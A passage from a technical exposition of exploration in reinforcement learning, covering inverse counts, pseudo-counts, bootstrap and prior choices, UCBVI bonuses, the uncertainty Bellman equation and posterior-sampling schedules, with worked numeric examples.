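O'Donoghue and colleagues use this as the inverse count, 1/n̂, and set the local uncertainty to β²/n̂. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, interpret n̂ as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ. A table is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. ΦᵀΦ then has the ordinary counts along its diagonal, and the formula gives 1/n.

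The inverse does not exist until the data cover every feature, so the agent starts from k times the identity matrix I and uses M = kI + ΦᵀΦ. The kI term is again a prior worth k imaginary tries, now for each feature.

Suppose there are two features and k is 1. The agent has tried an action 99 times in state A, which has features (1, 0), and three times in state B, which has features (0, 1). M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A state with features (x, y) therefore has an inverse count of x²/100 + y²/4.

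| State | Features | Real tries | Inverse count | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 99 | 0.010 | 100 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.250 | 4 |
| C | (0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.029 | 35 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.164 | 6.1 |

The agent has never been in C, but C is so much like A that it counts as having 35 tries. D is more like B and inherits little. If the agent now tries the action once in D, the effective count there rises by exactly 1, to 7.1, and B's rises from 4 to 4.6. The agent doesn't need to invert a matrix for this. It can update the inverse directly:

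M⁻¹ ← M⁻¹ − (M⁻¹ φ φᵀ M⁻¹) / (1 + φᵀ M⁻¹ φ)

The inherited confidence is justified if values are weighted sums of the features. Jin and colleagues show that this holds for every policy when the average rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features. The value of the action in C is then 0.96 times its value in A plus 0.28 times its value in B, so the agent can already calculate it without visiting C.

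Suppose we add a state E that has the same features as A, (1, 0), but contains a door that the features leave out. The action then has an effective count of 100 in E, even though the agent has never tried it there. With β = 1, the computed standard deviation is 0.1. If the door makes the action worth 1 more in E than in A, its true value is ten standard deviations above the estimate. The agent has no reason to explore E, and each further try in A lowers the computed uncertainty about E.

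Smaller mismatches do less damage. Jin and colleagues prove that if the environment is only approximately linear, within a distance ζ, their bound on regret gains a term proportional to ζ times the number of steps, so the guaranteed loss per step no longer shrinks to zero. Osband and colleagues added random errors to the features in a Deep Sea grid with N = 20. RLSVI tolerated moderate errors but failed with large ones, and it tolerated larger errors when it had more features. With 40 features per row, as many as there are state-action pairs in the row, the size of the errors made no difference.

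Everything therefore depends on which states the features treat as alike. The inverse count above uses the same features as the value estimate. Another method, the pseudo-count, gets its notion of similarity from a separate model that predicts how common each observation is. If the model gives an observation probability ρ before seeing it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the effective count is

n̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

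*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works through an example with four possible labels, each with a starting count of 1. A label that has appeared three times in sixteen observations has probability 4/20, which rises to 5/21 if it appears once more. The formula gives a count of 4, which is the three real appearances plus the starting count of 1.

A pseudo-count is a sound measure of familiarity with a state, which can be quite different from certainty about the state's value. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows this in a problem where the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the density-based bonus bears no relation to the uncertainty about which action is best. In the two-feature example, a state with features (0, 0) has value 0 whatever the weights are, so there is nothing to learn about its value,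 but a density model that has never seen such a state would still give it a high novelty score.

In other methods, it is easier to see how similarity is measured. *SUN* (2026) counts how many stored samples lie within a fixed radius of a new one, so a new sample with 49 neighbours starts with a count of 50. A large radius can make new samples look familiar when they lie near familiar ones, while a very small radius makes every sample look new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the inverse-count formula to a language model's internal activations, averaged over a whole answer, to choose varied answers from a large pool. With one 14-billion-parameter model, this improved verifier efficiency (how few answers have to be checked to find a correct one) by more than 50% on almost all tasks.

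Even after they compress the activations to 512 numbers, the matrix has 262,144 entries. *CDE* (2025) names this growth with dimension as a main obstacle to counting in large models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) adopts a method that avoids the matrix. Each visit gets a random label of +1 or −1. The average of n labels has mean 0 and variance 1/n, so a network that learns to predict the average label also provides an estimate of the inverse count.

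### When the record is empty

All the formulas with 1/n fail at n = 0, where exploration has to begin, because without a prior the uncertainty is infinite or undefined. Methods that get their spread from the data itself can instead give an uncertainty of zero.

The statistical bootstrap is the main example. It draws a new data set of the same size from the record, with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and takes the variation between such estimates as the uncertainty. If the record has only one item, every resample is identical and the measured uncertainty is zero. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) shows how this can mislead an agent choosing between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.01. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.02, twice that of the first. If the agent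 tries each action once, there is a 98% chance that it sees rewards of 0.01 and 0. Every resample then repeats those rewards, so the agent takes the first action forever.

More data of the same kind would not help, because after thirty tries of the second action there is still a 55% chance that the record contains only zeros. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) says that the plain bootstrap "grossly underestimates" the agent's uncertainty early on.

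Osband and Van Roy fix this by adding one invented outcome for each action before each decision, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and resampling from the real and invented outcomes together. In 20 simulations of each variant, the agents generally failed to learn without the invented outcomes, and adding them mattered far more than the choice of resampling method. They also show that when rewards are always 0 or 1, a weighted version of the bootstrap with the right invented data is identical to posterior sampling. One invented success and one invented failure per action correspond to a uniform prior. After thirty real failures of the second action, an agent with this prior still draws a value above 0.01 for it 73% of the time, so the agent would keep trying that action.

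This is more than a technicality when rewards are rare. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that if an agent has never seen a reward, its data cannot give it any reason to prefer one untried path to another. Value estimates fitted to resampled zeros may predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. The drive to explore must come from outside the data, and they are indifferent as to whether anyone calls it Bayesian. (In neural networks they supply it with a fixed random function added to each network.)

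The prior doesn't have to be true, at least in bandit problems. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls a prior that need not be true a "fake prior" and treats it as a parameter of the algorithm. With uniform or normal fake priors, the regret of posterior sampling over T rounds with K actions still grows no faster than √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

An optimistic starting value is the other way to make untried actions attractive. If every value starts at b with the weight of k tries, the estimate after n real tries is

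(k · b + n · observed average) / (k + n)

With b = 20 and k = 1, an action that always returns 0 has an estimate of 10 after one try and 1 after nineteen. The agent switches well before then if other actions look better. In a tabular version of Deep Sea, Osband and colleagues got almost the same results from RLSVI with a starting value of 0 as with the optimistic value H, because the random draws from the prior already supplied an incentive to explore. They prefer 0 because optimism doesn't carry over to estimates computed from features. If a state's only feature is 1 in one state and −1 in another, any weight that raises the first state's estimate lowers the second's.

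### Choosing the prior variance and the noise variance

An agent that explores with RLSVI needs a prior variance λ and a variance v for the noise it adds to its recorded rewards. Osband and colleagues tested a range of values for both on Deep Sea with N = 20 and ten features per row. They ran each combination for 5,000 episodes with ten random seeds, both with the usual deterministic rewards and with normally distributed noise of variance 1 added to every reward. All the grids contained treasure, and the prior mean was 0.

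A prior variance λ that was too small prevented learning, whatever the value of v and whether or not the rewards were noisy. The arithmetic for a single table entry, with λ = 0.000001 and v = 0.01, shows two reasons. First, the agent's draws for the unopened chest have a standard deviation of 0.001, but the penalty for walking there is 0.01, or ten standard deviations. Second, even if the agent found the treasure, the prior would have the weight of 10,000 imaginary tries that returned 0, so one real reward of 1 would raise the estimate to only 0.0001. Very large values of λ did no harm, which makes sense because the prior mean of 0 contained no useful information for a wide prior to throw away.

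With deterministic rewards, low values of the noise variance v did best, since a single try reveals an action's reward and the prior alone provides enough variety. With noisy rewards, v had to be about as large as the real noise variance. If it was much smaller, some runs settled too early on a policy that never opened the chest, and their regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. If v was too large, the agents still learned, but more slowly.

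A single unlucky result shows why the two mistakes are so unequal. Suppose the agent has opened the chest once and noise has turned the reward of 1 into −0.5. A result this low happens about 7% of the time. The prior is wide enough to ignore, and the agent will return only if it draws a value above the penalty of 0.01.

| Noise variance v | Standard deviation after one try | Chance of returning in an episode |
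|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 1 in 6 million |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 10 | 48% |

With v = 0.01, the agent gives up after one bad result, as the optimist did in the three-state example. With v = 100, it soon tries again, but needs a hundred times as many tries as the correct setting to reach the same certainty. A designer who doesn't know the noise level should therefore err on the high side. If an action can lead to several states with different values, the target that the agent averages also varies with the state it reaches, so v should be large enough to cover that variation as well as the noise in the reward.

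Bootstrap resampling avoids the choice because the variation in the resampled data reflects the noise in the environment and can differ from one state to another. With λ set to 100, it performed about as well as the best value of v, with and without noise in the rewards. It still needs the prior for state-action pairs the agent has never tried.

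## Carrying the uncertainty backward: bonuses, variances and sampled values

Once an agent has a local uncertainty for every state-action pair, it still has to work out how uncertain the value of its first decision is. It can add a bonus to each reward and run ordinary Bellman updates on the total, run a separate set of updates on variances, or add random noise to its data and compute values from the result, as RLSVI does. All three procedures work backward from the last decision, but they combine the uncertainties along a path differently and can give very different answers from the same data.

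### Adding a bonus to each reward

The plainest version is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed H. Before each episode, the agent takes these steps:

1. For every state-action pair, count the tries n and the share of them that led to each next state. These shares are the estimated probabilities P̂(s′).
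2. Set the value of every state after the last decision to zero.
3. Starting with the last decision and moving back to the first, compute Q(s, a) = r + Σ P̂(s′) V(s′) + b(s, a) for every pair, where b is the bonus. If the result is larger than H or than the same Q-value in the previous episode, use the smallest of the three. A pair without any tries gets the value H.
4. Set the value of each state to its largest Q-value.

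The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step of the episode and adds what it saw to the counts.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent also has to learn the penalties and every action has a bonus of 1/√n. It has tried "on" in A 100 times, "on" in B 25 times and "try" in C once, so the bonuses are 0.1, 0.2 and 1. If the average rewards match the earlier numbers, "try" gets a value of 0 + 1 = 1, "on" in B gets −0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.1, and "on" in A gets −0.1 + 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.1. The agent therefore chooses "on" in A, mostly because of the bonus two steps ahead.

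The older algorithm UCRL2 reaches a similar result by building a range of plausible transition probabilities for each pair and planning with the most favourable ones. Azar and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, because a pair has as many transition probabilities as there are next states, but only one Q-value. Putting the margin of error directly on the Q-value allows a smaller margin.

The calculation takes about as many operations as solving a fully known environment. With S states and A actions, each backward step takes about S²A operations. The agent can avoid most of this work by recalculating only after it has collected enough new data.

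### How large the bonus has to be

The simplest bonus in UCBVI is

b = 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ)

T is the total number of steps the agent will take, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. The H appears because next-state values can differ by as much as H.

These constants are large. With ten states, two actions, ten decisions per episode, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is 16.8, and the bonus stays above the highest possible value of 10 until the agent has tried a state-action pair about 13,850 times. The agent takes only 10,000 steps, so the bonus never distinguishes one action from another. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduces the factor from 7 to 2, with a slightly larger L. The net effect is to lower the threshold in this example to about 1,460 tries.

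Azar and colleagues also give a more refined bonus, which replaces the worst-case spread H with the estimated variance of the next state's value:

b = √(8L Var(V(s′))/n) + 14HL/(3n) + a correction

The correction allows for errors in the estimated values themselves. In the ten-state example, suppose the next state's value has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent has tried the pair 1,000 times. The three parts are then 0.18, 0.78 and at most 0.89. They total at most 1.86, compared with 37 for the simple bonus.

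The refined bonus also grows more slowly with episode length. The variances of next-state values along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The H standard deviations therefore add up to at most H√H, whereas H worst-case spreads add up to H². For H = 100, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

Drago and colleagues compared these bonuses in small random environments with three states and three actions. Even after a million episodes, the agent with the simple bonus had only begun to reduce its regret per episode, while the agents with variance-based bonuses did far better. In a five-state version of RiverSwim, tightening the constants in the refined bonus reduced regret by a factor of 1.87. MVP, a rival method with a stronger theoretical guarantee, did not visibly improve within the length of the test because its constants are even larger. These results are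 a reason to tune the constant in front of 1/√n, although a smaller constant may void the guarantee.

### The same idea without a model

UCBVI stores estimated transition probabilities. Q-learning doesn't need them, and Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, show how to add a bonus to it. The agent keeps a separate Q-value for each step of the episode and starts all of them at H. At every step, it does the following:

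1. Take the action with the highest Q-value, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Raise the count t for that action, state and step by one.
3. Compute the bonus b = c√(H³ι/t), where c is a constant and ι a logarithm much like L.
4. Replace Q(s, a) with (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + V(s′) + b], where α = (H + 1)/(H + t).
5. Set V(s) to the largest Q-value in s, or to H if that is smaller.

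An ordinary Q-learning agent in the three-state example stops in A, so it never makes the updates that would carry the uncertainty back from C. Here the high starting values solve that problem because every path begins with a high value estimate, and the updates spread decreases backward rather than increases.

The learning rate α matters as much as the bonus. A rate of 1/t would give every past target the same weight, including early ones that used next-state values the agent has since corrected. With H = 10 and 100 tries, the ten most recent targets have 10% of the weight under 1/t, but 67% under the rate above. Jin and colleagues consider this difference crucial, because in earlier analyses Q-learning needed exponentially more data as H grew.

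Each step takes only a few operations, however many states there are, and the agent stores SAH values instead of S²AH transition probabilities. In return, the proven regret is larger than for the best methods with a model by a factor of √H, even with a variance-based bonus. (According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a later algorithm called UCB-Advantage closes this gap.)

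### Why bonuses add up to too much

In the three-state example with learned penalties, the bonuses along the path add up to 1.3. If the three unknowns are independent, their variances add, so the true standard deviation of the path's total reward is only √(0.01 + 0.04 + 1), or about 1.02.

The overstatement is small here because one unknown dominates. It is largest when many equal unknowns lie along a path, as in an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which it has tried n times. One gives a single reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The other leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. All transitions are deterministic.

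The agent's uncertainty about both actions is the same. The estimated average of the single reward has variance σ²/n. Each estimate in the chain has variance σ²/(Hn), and H of these add up to σ²/n. An agent that adds one standard deviation to each reward gets a different answer:

- single reward: σ/√n
- chain: H · σ/√(Hn) = √H · σ/√n

For H = 10, the chain's bonus is 3.2 times too large. The agent has to take the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses are equal. A smaller constant doesn't help, because it shrinks both bonuses by the same factor.

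O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with H = 10 and σ = 1, averaging the results over 500 random seeds. The single reward averaged 1 and the chain averaged 0, so every trip through the chain added 1 to the agent's regret. An agent that passed variances backward quickly settled on the single reward. An agent with a bonus took much longer and had much higher regret, even after they tuned the size of its bonus. They show the difference only as a curve. The agents also chose actions differently, since the first used random sampling and the second always took the highest total, with a bonus multiplied by the logarithm of time. The experiment therefore supports the argument about √H, but does not measure how much of the extra regret that factor caused.

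### Passing variances backward

The remedy in the chain is to add variances and take the square root only at the end. The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) does this for any environment that meets its assumptions. O'Donoghue and colleagues start from an inequality, their Lemma 1:

Var Q(s, a) ≤ ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′) P̄(s′) Var Q(s′, a′)

Var is the variance under the agent's current beliefs, ν(s, a) is the local uncertainty, P̄(s′) is the average probability of moving to s′ under those beliefs, and π(a′) is the probability that the policy takes a′ there. The sum runs over all next states and actions. The variance is zero after the last decision.

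Their Theorem 1 replaces the inequality with an equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′) P̄(s′) u(s′, a′)

For any fixed policy, exactly one u solves this equation, and it is at least as large as the true variance of the Q-value at every state-action pair. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with local uncertainty in place of reward. An agent can use it as follows:

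1. Compute the average Q-values, Q̄, of the current policy by ordinary backward updates.
2. Compute ν for every pair, for instance as β²/n.
3. Set u to zero after the last decision and apply the UBE backward to the first.
4. In each state, draw a standard normal number ζ for every action, and take the action with the largest Q̄ + ζ√u.

With a discount factor γ, the later uncertainty enters with a factor of γ², because variances scale with the square. The agent runs two sets of updates instead of one, so the extra cost is small. Because u follows a Bellman equation, a neural network can also learn it in the same way as it learns Q-values, and O'Donoghue and colleagues report better scores than epsilon-greedy in 51 of 57 Atari games. (Whether a correct variance is enough for good exploration is a separate question, since step 4 draws new numbers in every state.)

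The proof of the lemma starts from the Bellman equation for one possible environment, Q = μ + Σ π(a′) P(s′) Q(s′, a′), where μ is the average reward. It has four steps:

1. The agent never returns to s within the episode, so what it doesn't know about μ is independent of everything that follows. The variance of Q is therefore Var(μ) plus the variance of the sum.
2. The weights π(a′) P̄(s′) add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the terms P(s′) Q(s′, a′)/P̄(s′). The variance of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the variances.
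3. For the same reason as in step 1, P(s′) and Q(s′, a′) are independent. The variance of their product is then Var(P) times the mean of Q², plus P̄² times Var(Q). Because Q is never larger than Qmax, the first part is at most Qmax² Var(P).
4. Putting the pieces together gives Var(μ) + Qmax² Σ Var(P)/P̄, which is the definition of ν, plus the weighted average of the later variances.

The theorem follows by working backward from the end, where both u and the true variance are zero. If u is at least as large as the true variance at one step, then one step earlier the right-hand side of the UBE is at least as large as that of the lemma, so u is at least as large as the true variance there too.

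### What the theorem assumes

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that average rewards lie within known limits, which gives Qmax. The policy must also be fixed, so u describes the value of following that policy, not the value of acting optimally. In the three-state example, the value of acting optimally is less uncertain.

The proof also requires the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs to be independent. Luis, Bottero and colleagues state a form of this as a separate assumption in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023). Independence holds for a table in which each pair has its own counts, but fails when features or a neural network carry information from one pair to another.

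When an environment lets the agent return to a state, one can treat each state as H different states, one for each step of the episode. This makes the beliefs independent only if the agent also keeps separate counts for each step. If it pools the counts, all H copies share the same unknowns.

Suppose an agent spends ten steps in one state and gets the same unknown average reward each time, and its estimate of that reward has a standard deviation of 0.32 (a variance of 0.1). Any error in the estimate is repeated at all ten steps, so the total has a standard deviation of 3.2. The UBE adds ten variances of 0.1 and gives a standard deviation of 1, which is less than a third of the true figure, even though the theorem describes it as an upper bound.

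### When moves are random

Even where the assumptions hold, the UBE can overstate the uncertainty considerably. Suppose an agent is unsure about a single state-action pair, whose value X has variance 1. To reach it, the agent must succeed at three moves in a row, each with a known success probability of 1/2. A failed move leads to a state whose value the agent knows.

The Q-value of the first move is then X/8 plus a known number, so its variance is 1/64. The UBE gives 1/8 because it multiplies the variance by 1/2 at each move instead of by 1/4. This makes the standard deviation 0.35 instead of 0.125. The ratio of the computed variance to the true variance doubles with every move, so after ten moves the computed standard deviation is 32 times too large.

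The looseness comes from step 2 of the proof. The variance of an average equals the average of the variances only if all the terms vary together by the same amount, and in this example one of the two next states does not vary.

An agent that adds a bonus of 1 to the reward of the uncertain pair passes back 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, which are the true standard deviations here. Bonuses therefore overestimate uncertainty when a path has many independent unknowns, while the UBE does so when reaching the unknown depends on chance.

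Hans and Udluft had an earlier method that gets both cases right. In its simplified form, the variance of a Q-value is

Σ (γP̂)² Var(V′) + Σ (r + γV′)² Var(P̂) + Σ P̂² Var(r)

with each sum over the next states, and V′ as the value of the next state. The squared probability gives 1/4 per move, and so 1/64 after three. But the formula treats all errors as independent, and errors in transition probabilities never are, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, both worth exactly 5. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities, since the result is 5 either way. After 100 tries split evenly, with a starting count of 1 for each state, the formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.35.

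The full version, which tracks correlations, removes this error, but its memory use can grow as S⁵A³, compared with S²A for the simplified form. For the 18-state, four-action maze in which Hans and Udluft tested it, that means storing up to 121 million numbers instead of 1,296.

### Correcting the uncertainty Bellman equation

Luis and colleagues keep the form of the UBE and correct its local term. Zhou and colleagues had already tightened that term in 2020 by using estimated next-state values instead of the worst case Qmax. Their term, w(s), is the variance that unknown transition probabilities cause when each next state has its average value. Luis and colleagues prove that the solution equals the true variance exactly if the local term is

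w(s) − g(s), where g(s) = E[ Var( V(s′) − V̄(s′) ) ]

V(s′) is the value of the next state in one possible environment, V̄(s′) is its average over all environments the agent considers possible, and Var is the variance due to the random choice of next state. The UBE averages the variances of the next states' values. But an action's value is an average over next states, and independent errors partly cancel in that average, so the correction g subtracts the amount that cancels.

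In the example with three random moves, w is zero because the agent knows the probabilities. The difference between V(s′) and V̄(s′) is X minus its mean if the move succeeds, and zero if it fails. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so g is a quarter of the later variance.

| Moves from the uncertain pair | Half the later variance | Correction g | Corrected result | UBE without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
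| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

Luis and colleagues give their own example, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain too. One state leads with probability 0.6 or 0.7 to another whose value has variance 25. The older method adds a local term of 5.0 to 0.65 · 25 and gets 21.3. Subtracting the correction of 5.6 gives the true variance, 15.7, so the older result is 36% too high.

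In both examples, the corrected local term is negative. In practice, estimates from samples are imprecise and real environments violate the assumptions, so the computed variance can also become negative. Luis and colleagues therefore raise any local term below some minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of zero, the results are still no larger than those of the older method. But in the example with three random moves, every local term is negative, so a minimum of zero removes the whole correction and the result is 1/8 again. In their Deep Sea experiments, a minimum of −0.05 worked better than zero.

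The correction also requires more computation. To estimate g, the agent has to sample N possible environments from its beliefs and compute values for each, so it solves N + 2 Bellman equations instead of two.

Luis and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea for 1,000 episodes with five seeds per grid size. With the corrected equation, the agent had the lowest regret at every size and needed the fewest episodes to find the treasure reliably. The older form of the UBE did worse. PSRL, which draws a complete model of the environment and acts optimally in it, learned more slowly than any of the optimistic methods.

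They also tested the methods in seven connected rooms, where episodes last 40 steps, moves fail 5% of the time and the agent can return to the same cell. The corrected equation again had the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes. They compared it with an agent that skips the UBE and uses the variance of the N sampled Q-values. That agent explored for longer because its variances were larger. This result is hard to read as support for the theorem, because if the corrected equation gave the true variance, the two methods should agree when N is large. The rooms violate the assumption that no state recurs, which made the UBE's variance too small in the example with ten visits to the same reward. The better result may therefore come partly from an underestimate that happened to suit the task.

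Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) partly gave up the exact form when they moved to neural networks in a longer follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. The local term w, estimated from the networks, was often only about 0.001, too small to train another network on. They replaced it with the variance among several value networks at the same state and action, which takes less computation and gives a larger signal.

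The replacement overstates the uncertainty again, because the disagreement at one step already includes uncertainty about later steps. In the three-state example, the policy "on, on, try" has a true variance of 1 in every state. With this local term and no discounting, the equation gives 1 in C, 2 in B and 3 in A, because it adds the same uncertainty again at each step.

### Fitting values to noisy data

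RLSVI needs no formula for the variance. For each state-action pair, let φ be a vector of features and φᵀθ the estimated Q-value, with weights θ that the agent has to learn. Before each episode, the agent of Osband and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Add a random number z, with mean 0 and variance v, to every recorded reward.
2. Draw a random weight vector θ̂ from the prior, which has variance λ for each weight.
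3. Set the sampled values Q̃ to zero after the last decision.
4. For each recorded transition, compute the target r + z + max Q̃(s′, a′).
5. Find the weights θ that minimize the sum of (target − φᵀθ)² plus (v/λ) times the squared distance between θ and θ̂. These weights define the new Q̃.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, with the same z and θ̂, until there have been H passes.

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q̃ at each step of the episode. Without the noise in steps 1 and 2, this is ordinary least-squares value iteration, so adapting an existing implementation takes very little new code.

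It isn't obvious that fitting to deliberately corrupted data gives a sensible picture of what the agent doesn't know. For a single regression, the result is exact. Suppose targets y are a weighted sum of features plus normal noise of variance v, and the prior for the weights is normal with mean θ̄ and variance λ. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the features of the recorded data. By the standard formulas, the posterior, meaning the agent's belief after seeing the data, is normal with

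mean M⁻¹ (Xᵀy/v + θ̄/λ) and covariance M⁻¹, where M = XᵀX/v + I/λ

The noisy fit gives the weights

θ̃ = M⁻¹ (Xᵀ(y + z)/v + θ̂/λ)

The noisy weights average to the posterior mean, because z averages zero and θ̂ averages θ̄. For the covariance, the terms inside the brackets are XᵀX/v from z and I/λ from θ̂. They sum to M, and multiplying by M⁻¹ on both sides leaves M⁻¹. The noisy weights are also normal, since they are a linear function of normal variables, so a noisy fit is a draw from the posterior.

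We can check this with one unknown number. Suppose an agent has seen four rewards with an average of 0.5, v and λ are both 1, and the prior mean is 0. The posterior has mean 4 · 0.5/5 = 0.4 and variance 1/5. The noisy fit is the sum of four noisy rewards and one prior draw, divided by 5, so it has the same mean and a variance of (4 + 1)/25 = 1/5.

If the agent left out the random prior draw and always pulled the fit towards 0, the variance would be 4/25. With no data, it would be zero, as with the plain bootstrap, instead of 1.

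The exact match does not extend to the whole procedure, because later targets contain the maximum of an earlier random fit. Osband and colleagues state that RLSVI does not combine information as well as a fully Bayesian method would. They justify it as a practical approximation, citing its proven regret bound and its results. If the table is small enough, an agent can use PSRL instead. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for PSRL.

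The main drawback of RLSVI is that the agent goes through all its recorded data H times before every episode, and the record keeps growing. With fixed features, the matrix M is the same in every pass, so the agent has to invert it only once per episode. The agent can also limit the record to recent data, or update several noisy estimates in parallel and pick one at random for each episode. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) describes a later algorithm, HyperAgent, which replaces the repeated fits with small updates. When values are stored in a table, the variance of HyperAgent's sampled values still falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits, and noise in the Bellman updates still carries the uncertainty backward.

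### Why the noise must stay the same in every pass

If RLSVI drew new noise for each of the H passes, each fit would still be a correct posterior draw on its own, but the draws would partly cancel out, as in the four-state example. With ten visits to one unknown reward, the sampled values have the correct standard deviation of 3.2 if every pass uses the same noise, but only 1 if each pass draws new noise.

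The UBE makes the same error when a state recurs, since it also treats one unknown as ten independent ones. The table compares the methods on the three examples for a fixed policy. Each bonus is one standard deviation, and the noise in RLSVI matches the agent's uncertainty about each reward.

| Standard deviation at the first decision | True | Bonuses | UBE | RLSVI, same noise | RLSVI, new noise each pass |
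|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent unknown rewards in a chain, variance 0.1 each | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unknown behind three moves of probability 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The same unknown reward ten times, variance 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |

Only RLSVI with constant noise is right in all three cases. It draws one value for each unknown and applies the Bellman updates to those values, so it needs no separate rule for combining uncertainties. A bonus is right when a single unknown dominates and too large otherwise, which wastes episodes but rarely makes the agent stop exploring too early. The UBE's variance can be too large or too small. If the agent can return to the same state within an episode, a small computed variance does not show that it has explored enough.

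## Acting on the uncertainty for a whole episode

Once the uncertainty has reached the first decision, an agent commonly acts on it by using either an upper estimate, as an optimistic agent does, or a random draw, as in posterior sampling. An upper estimate stays the same until the data change, but each draw is different, so an agent that uses draws also needs a rule for when to draw again. A bad rule can eliminate the benefit of carrying the uncertainty backward.

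### An upper estimate or a random draw

In the three-state example, the unknown value Z of "try" has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimistic agent adds one standard deviation to its estimates, so it values "on" at 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. It therefore goes all the way to C in every episode until new data change its estimates enough to stop it. It doesn't need to remember a plan, because the value of 0.8 in A is calculated on the assumption that it will go on from B, and the same estimates make it do so when it gets there.

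An agent that draws Z sets out in only 42% of episodes. In return, it is less likely to abandon a good action after one bad result, and it does not add up separate bonuses along the path. Osband and colleagues expect well-designed upper estimates to be about as efficient as posterior sampling if they account for how the uncertainties of different state-action pairs are related. But such estimates are often intractable to compute.

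*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) points out a drawback of random draws. How often the agent picks an action depends only on the probability that the action is best, not on how much better it might be. If the standard deviation of Z were 10 instead of 1, learning Z exactly would be worth about 13 times as much per later episode, but the sampling agent would set out in 49% of episodes instead of 42%. The optimist's estimate for the first move would rise from 0.8 to 9.8.

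### What happens with a new draw in every state

Suppose the agent draws a new Z in every state. In A, it goes on if Z is above 0.2, which has probability 0.42. In B, only one penalty lies ahead, so it goes on if Z is above 0.1, which has probability 0.46. The agent therefore reaches C in about 19% of episodes, instead of the 42% it would reach with a single draw. In C it draws again and takes "try" only if the new Z is positive, so it learns something in just under 10% of episodes. It also incurs penalties on the trips it abandons, so its penalties average 0.63 per try, compared with 0.2 for an agent that keeps its draw.

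On longer paths the difference becomes enormous, even if the total penalty stays at 0.2.

| States on the path | Reaches the last state with one draw per episode | With a new draw in every state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% of episodes | 19% |
| 5 | 42% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 42% | 1 episode in 1,200 |
| 20 | 42% | 1 in 2.8 million |

Reaching the end of a path of 20 states takes 19 moves. The agent makes each move with probability below one half, so it reaches the end in fewer than 1 in 500,000 episodes, whatever the exact penalties are.

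If the agent draws Z = 1.30 in A, the Bellman updates correctly give "on" a value of 1.10. That value assumes that the agent will go on from B and then take "try", but if the agent draws again in B, it may no longer choose to do either.

Dearden and colleagues' own method, Q-value sampling, had this flaw. In every state, their agent drew a value for each action from that action's distribution and took the action with the highest draw. Osband and colleagues call it the only earlier work to explore with random samples of the value function, but say it does not explore deeply because it draws new values at every step.

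In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) argued that an agent should draw one complete hypothesis about the environment at the start of each trial, compute the best policy for it, and follow that policy until the trial ends. He compared this to how people test a hypothesis, by following one coherent course of action before forming a new idea. This also reduces computation, since the agent solves only one sampled environment per trial.

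*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* compares the two schedules on a chain of states that extends N steps to the left and right of the start. One end gives a reward, and the agent considers both ends equally likely to be the one. An agent that draws once per episode picks an end, walks there, and learns which end has the reward after one episode. An agent that draws at every step needs at least 2^N episodes before it can expect a reward, according to the tutorial. This is an extreme case, because the agent already knows everything except what is at the ends, so it learns nothing until it reaches one. When the agent starts without knowing any of the transitions or rewards, drawing at every step does less badly but is still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grows with the length of the chain.

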